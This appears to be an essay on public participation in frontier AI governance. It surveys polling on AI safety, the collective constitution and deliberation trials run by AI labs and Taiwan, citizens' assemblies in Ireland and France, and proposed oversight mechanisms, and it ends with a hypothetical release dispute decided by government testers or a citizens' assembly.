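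Many questions also leave out a policy's drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question about standards mentioned slower development, but not whether the delay would be two months or ten years. The poll also found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people rank that against safety. Support can weaken when people learn about an alternative. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that fewer people backed a state moratorium on data centres if companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and limit local environmental harm.

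The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used a harder test, making about 1,000 likely voters choose between policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for such standards and wrote the options, but respondents to the Fox News question also chose caution over competition with China.

Polls are good evidence of the direction most Americans favour and of their distrust of AI companies. They can't show how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, and they don't show that people care enough to punish politicians who ignore their views. In Gold's poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last of 13 issues.

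### The publicly written constitution of 2023

Some trials have asked people to write rules for AI instead of approving or rejecting a pollster's wording. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules the model could not follow, which left 275 statements.

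Software then sorted participants into two groups based on how they voted. To score a statement, the organisers multiplied together the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. One with 99% and 50% scored about 0.5, even though most people supported it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't protect a minority too small to form its own group, such as people with a rare disability.

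Anthropic trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions, one using the public's rules and the other using Anthropic's own. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, but the one with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

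This result counters the fear that public rules would make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public writes better rules than experts, because a different group of experts might also have stressed impartiality. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and participants did not have to decide which rule should take priority when two conflicted. The organisers also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

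The trial had little effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights. "Various external experts" in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with the much longer constitution of 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

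### Trials by OpenAI, Meta and Taiwan

In May 2023 OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each for teams to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winning team used online discussions among Americans to draft guidelines on how a chatbot should handle requests such as those for medical advice. The grants paid for prototypes and did not commit OpenAI to adopting any rule. In January 2024 the company said it would set up a team to build on the prototypes.

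OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger trial that grew out of that work. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

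Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers chose some to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) covers two that they did not adopt, which would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. OpenAI had a serious reason to be cautious about tailored political content, because participants judged single answers and did not consider what millions of such messages might do. But less than two months later, Altman announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults. The trial may or may not have influenced him, but OpenAI made both decisions itself.

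OpenAI acknowledges several other limits. Its staff chose the requests, every participant had to read English, about a third lived in the United States, and nobody asked participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant. It could easily fix the last of these by sending participants the drafts.

Meta gave people more time to discuss in forums it ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and treated the results as advice. The lab brings random samples of people together in small online groups, with briefing material and access to experts. In December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. Most participants in each country accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to an AI.

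In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, ran a trial in which it sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers to mirror the population. The volunteers spent a day discussing false information online, including advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities. That July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The government was already under pressure to act on fraud, so the trial may have done more to build support for the law than to change its content.

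The trials show that ordinary people can produce usable rules for AI within days or weeks. None let participants decide whether a lab should train or release a model, and in the companies' trials the sponsor chose the question and made the final decision.

### What deliberation changes

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which measures how opinions change when people learn more. Researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, let them talk in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The best studies also survey a control group that does not take part.

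In September 2019, *America in One Room* brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend, with 844 others as a control group. Many views changed sharply. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to take fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to about one-third. Fishkin and colleagues (2024) found that about a year later, participants still differed from the control group in their interest in politics and in how they voted. This is good evidence of a lasting effect on engagement, but not that every new opinion lasted.

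Discussion does not always change participants' minds. In a 2002 experiment near New Haven, Connecticut, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomly varied which of two local issues groups discussed first. Discussion changed opinions on sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about, but had little effect on opinions about a familiar airport dispute. Views on frontier AI may be more like those on tax sharing, since most people have never had to decide how much testing is enough.

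Deliberation can also make people more willing to accept a cost. Texas electricity companies held eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Texas began requiring renewable power in 1999 and later led the country in wind energy. In ordinary polls on AI, people rarely have to weigh a benefit against its price.

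The choice of participants and moderators matters a lot. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein had liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss three political issues in separate groups. Both sides became more extreme, and members of each group agreed with one another more. An assembly filled with people already alarmed or already enthusiastic about AI might do the same.

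Even a well-run deliberative event changes the views of only the people who attend. Two weeks before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, about 350 Australians took part in a deliberative poll, and 73% supported the proposal by the end. In the referendum, only 45% of voters did. Critics of assemblies can reasonably ask why a few hundred people should prevail. Defenders can reply that the participants had studied the question, but an assembly that blocked a popular AI product would need a better answer for people who had not taken part.

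### Ireland and France

Ireland shows how an assembly can lead to a binding decision. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens chosen to mirror the population, with a judge as chair, spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution almost entirely banned. They heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then studied their report. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

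France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had less power to get its proposals adopted. President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The citizens made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. In early 2021, members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

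The Irish assembly had a narrower question than the French one, and its next step was fixed because only a referendum could change the constitution. Ministers could alter the French proposals one at a time without openly rejecting the whole report. A government that wants an AI assembly to influence policy should therefore decide how it will handle the assembly's recommendations before the assembly meets.

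Irish voters do not always follow assemblies either. In March 2024 they rejected two constitutional changes that grew out of an assembly on gender equality, with 68% and 74% voting no, after the government had altered the proposed wording. A 2020 review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of 55 cases. The OECD had this information for only some of the assemblies it studied, and governments may be more willing to report on assemblies whose recommendations they followed.

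### Mechanisms proposed for frontier AI

Several proposals would give the public, or people acting for it, some influence over frontier AI. The proposals differ most in what they would let these people do about a release that looked dangerous.

| Mechanism | Power over a risky release | Who could ignore or overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Global citizens' assembly | Publicly call for a delay | Any lab or government |
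| Public seats on a lab's board | See internal evidence and vote | The other directors, if they have a majority |
| Independent evaluators who report publicly | Expose the danger; block the release only if a law says so | The lab, unless the law binds it |
| Approval by the legislature | Block the release | Courts, or a later vote |
| Public risk threshold | Block any model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit | Whoever controls the estimate |

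Landemore and Tang want their citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI to represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments, so that every side in the race could trust it. A global assembly would address the complaint that Americans or Chinese would otherwise decide for everyone. In an assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States.

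That balance would be fair to individuals, but neither the US nor the Chinese government would have to accept the result. Chinese members might also be unable to speak freely about their own government. The closest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, which brought together 100 people from 49 countries to discuss climate change. It presented its declaration at that year's United Nations climate summit but had little visible effect on the negotiations. An assembly on AI could not force a reluctant leader to slow down, though it could give cautious leaders political cover.

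Public seats on a lab's board would give outsiders better access to the evidence. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board of companies with more than 2,000 workers, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has the deciding vote in a tie. Two public directors on a lab's board of seven would lose any vote in which the other five agreed. They would probably also have to keep what they learned confidential. They would be most useful for asking questions before a launch, and they could do more if the law let them report serious dangers to a regulator.

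Evaluators who report publicly can inform everyone else's decisions, but they need guaranteed access. Kornbluh describes a plan for California to have state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest labs. The bill in Congress for government-assigned testers would cover a model's broad internal use as well as its release, though officials could pick lenient testers, as labs can now. Kornbluh also wants citizens to be able to sue to enforce the rules, which would help if officials refused to act.

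Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide for a whole country, but they may be too slow to approve each model. The US government must notify Congress of large foreign arms sales, usually 30 days in advance, and a sale goes ahead unless Congress blocks it by resolution. Congress has never stopped a sale this way, partly because the president can veto the resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. An AI law could instead block each model until Congress approved it, but then a deadlocked Congress could hold up safe models too.

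Legislatures are better suited to setting a general limit. Dutch law, for example, requires that by 2050 flood defences leave nobody living behind them with more than about a one in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Engineers then use centuries of water-level records to work out how high each dyke must be. AI has no comparable records, so a limit on AI risk would also need a rule for when risk estimates disagree.

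### One disputed release under two procedures

Suppose an AI lab wants to release a model in spring 2027. In the lab's own tests, the model gave no useful help with making a biological weapon in 50 attempts. Outside testers who tried harder got useful help in 3 of 50 attempts. The lab says the outside test was unrealistic. The table shows how two invented procedures would handle the dispute. The first resembles the bill that would give government-assigned testers a role, and the second uses a national assembly whose members have already been chosen by lottery.

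| Date in 2027 | Testers assigned by the government | Citizens' assembly with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The lab submits the model, and a regulator assigns two teams | The lab submits the model, and the lab and its critics each name three experts |
| 20–21 March | The teams run new tests | Members question the experts |
| 31 March | The teams publish their findings, without dangerous details | Both sides answer members' written questions |
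| 10–11 April | The regulator studies the lab's written reply | Members deliberate and vote, and 60% can block the release |
| 14 April | The regulator must approve, set conditions or refuse; if it misses the date, the model stays blocked | The lab must obey the vote unless the legislature overrides it |

The testers are better equipped to settle the factual dispute because they produce new evidence. If both teams also got dangerous help from the model, the lab's claim that the first outside test was unrealistic would be much harder to believe. The assembly, by contrast, would have only the two conflicting tests and six experts who disagreed about them.

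The new tests may leave a range of possible risks. Suppose the teams estimate the model's yearly chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack at between one in 10,000 and one in 500, and the legal limit is one in 5,000. The regulator could then approve or refuse the release, depending on which end of the range it trusted. An assembly could reasonably judge how cautious to be under that uncertainty, so the procedures would work better together than as alternatives.

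Both take about six weeks. If Chinese labs kept working at the same pace, one such delay would use up about half of the estimated 90-day American lead. A country could not accept that delay for every minor update, but it could reserve the full procedure for disputed tests and let uncontested models through sooner. The assembly would also have to be set up in advance, since choosing and preparing members can take months.

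Whoever runs the assembly could influence its answer by choosing the experts or writing the question. Letting the lab and its critics each name experts reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because an organised company may present its case better. Members could be allowed to call witnesses whom neither side had suggested.

The voting rule matters just as much. Suppose that 55% of the public would want to block this model after hearing the evidence, and that 150 randomly chosen members vote independently. If a simple majority can block the release, the chance of a block is about 87%. If blocking requires 60%, the chance falls to about 13%. The legislature should set the rule before any lab submits a model, when nobody knows which company it will help.
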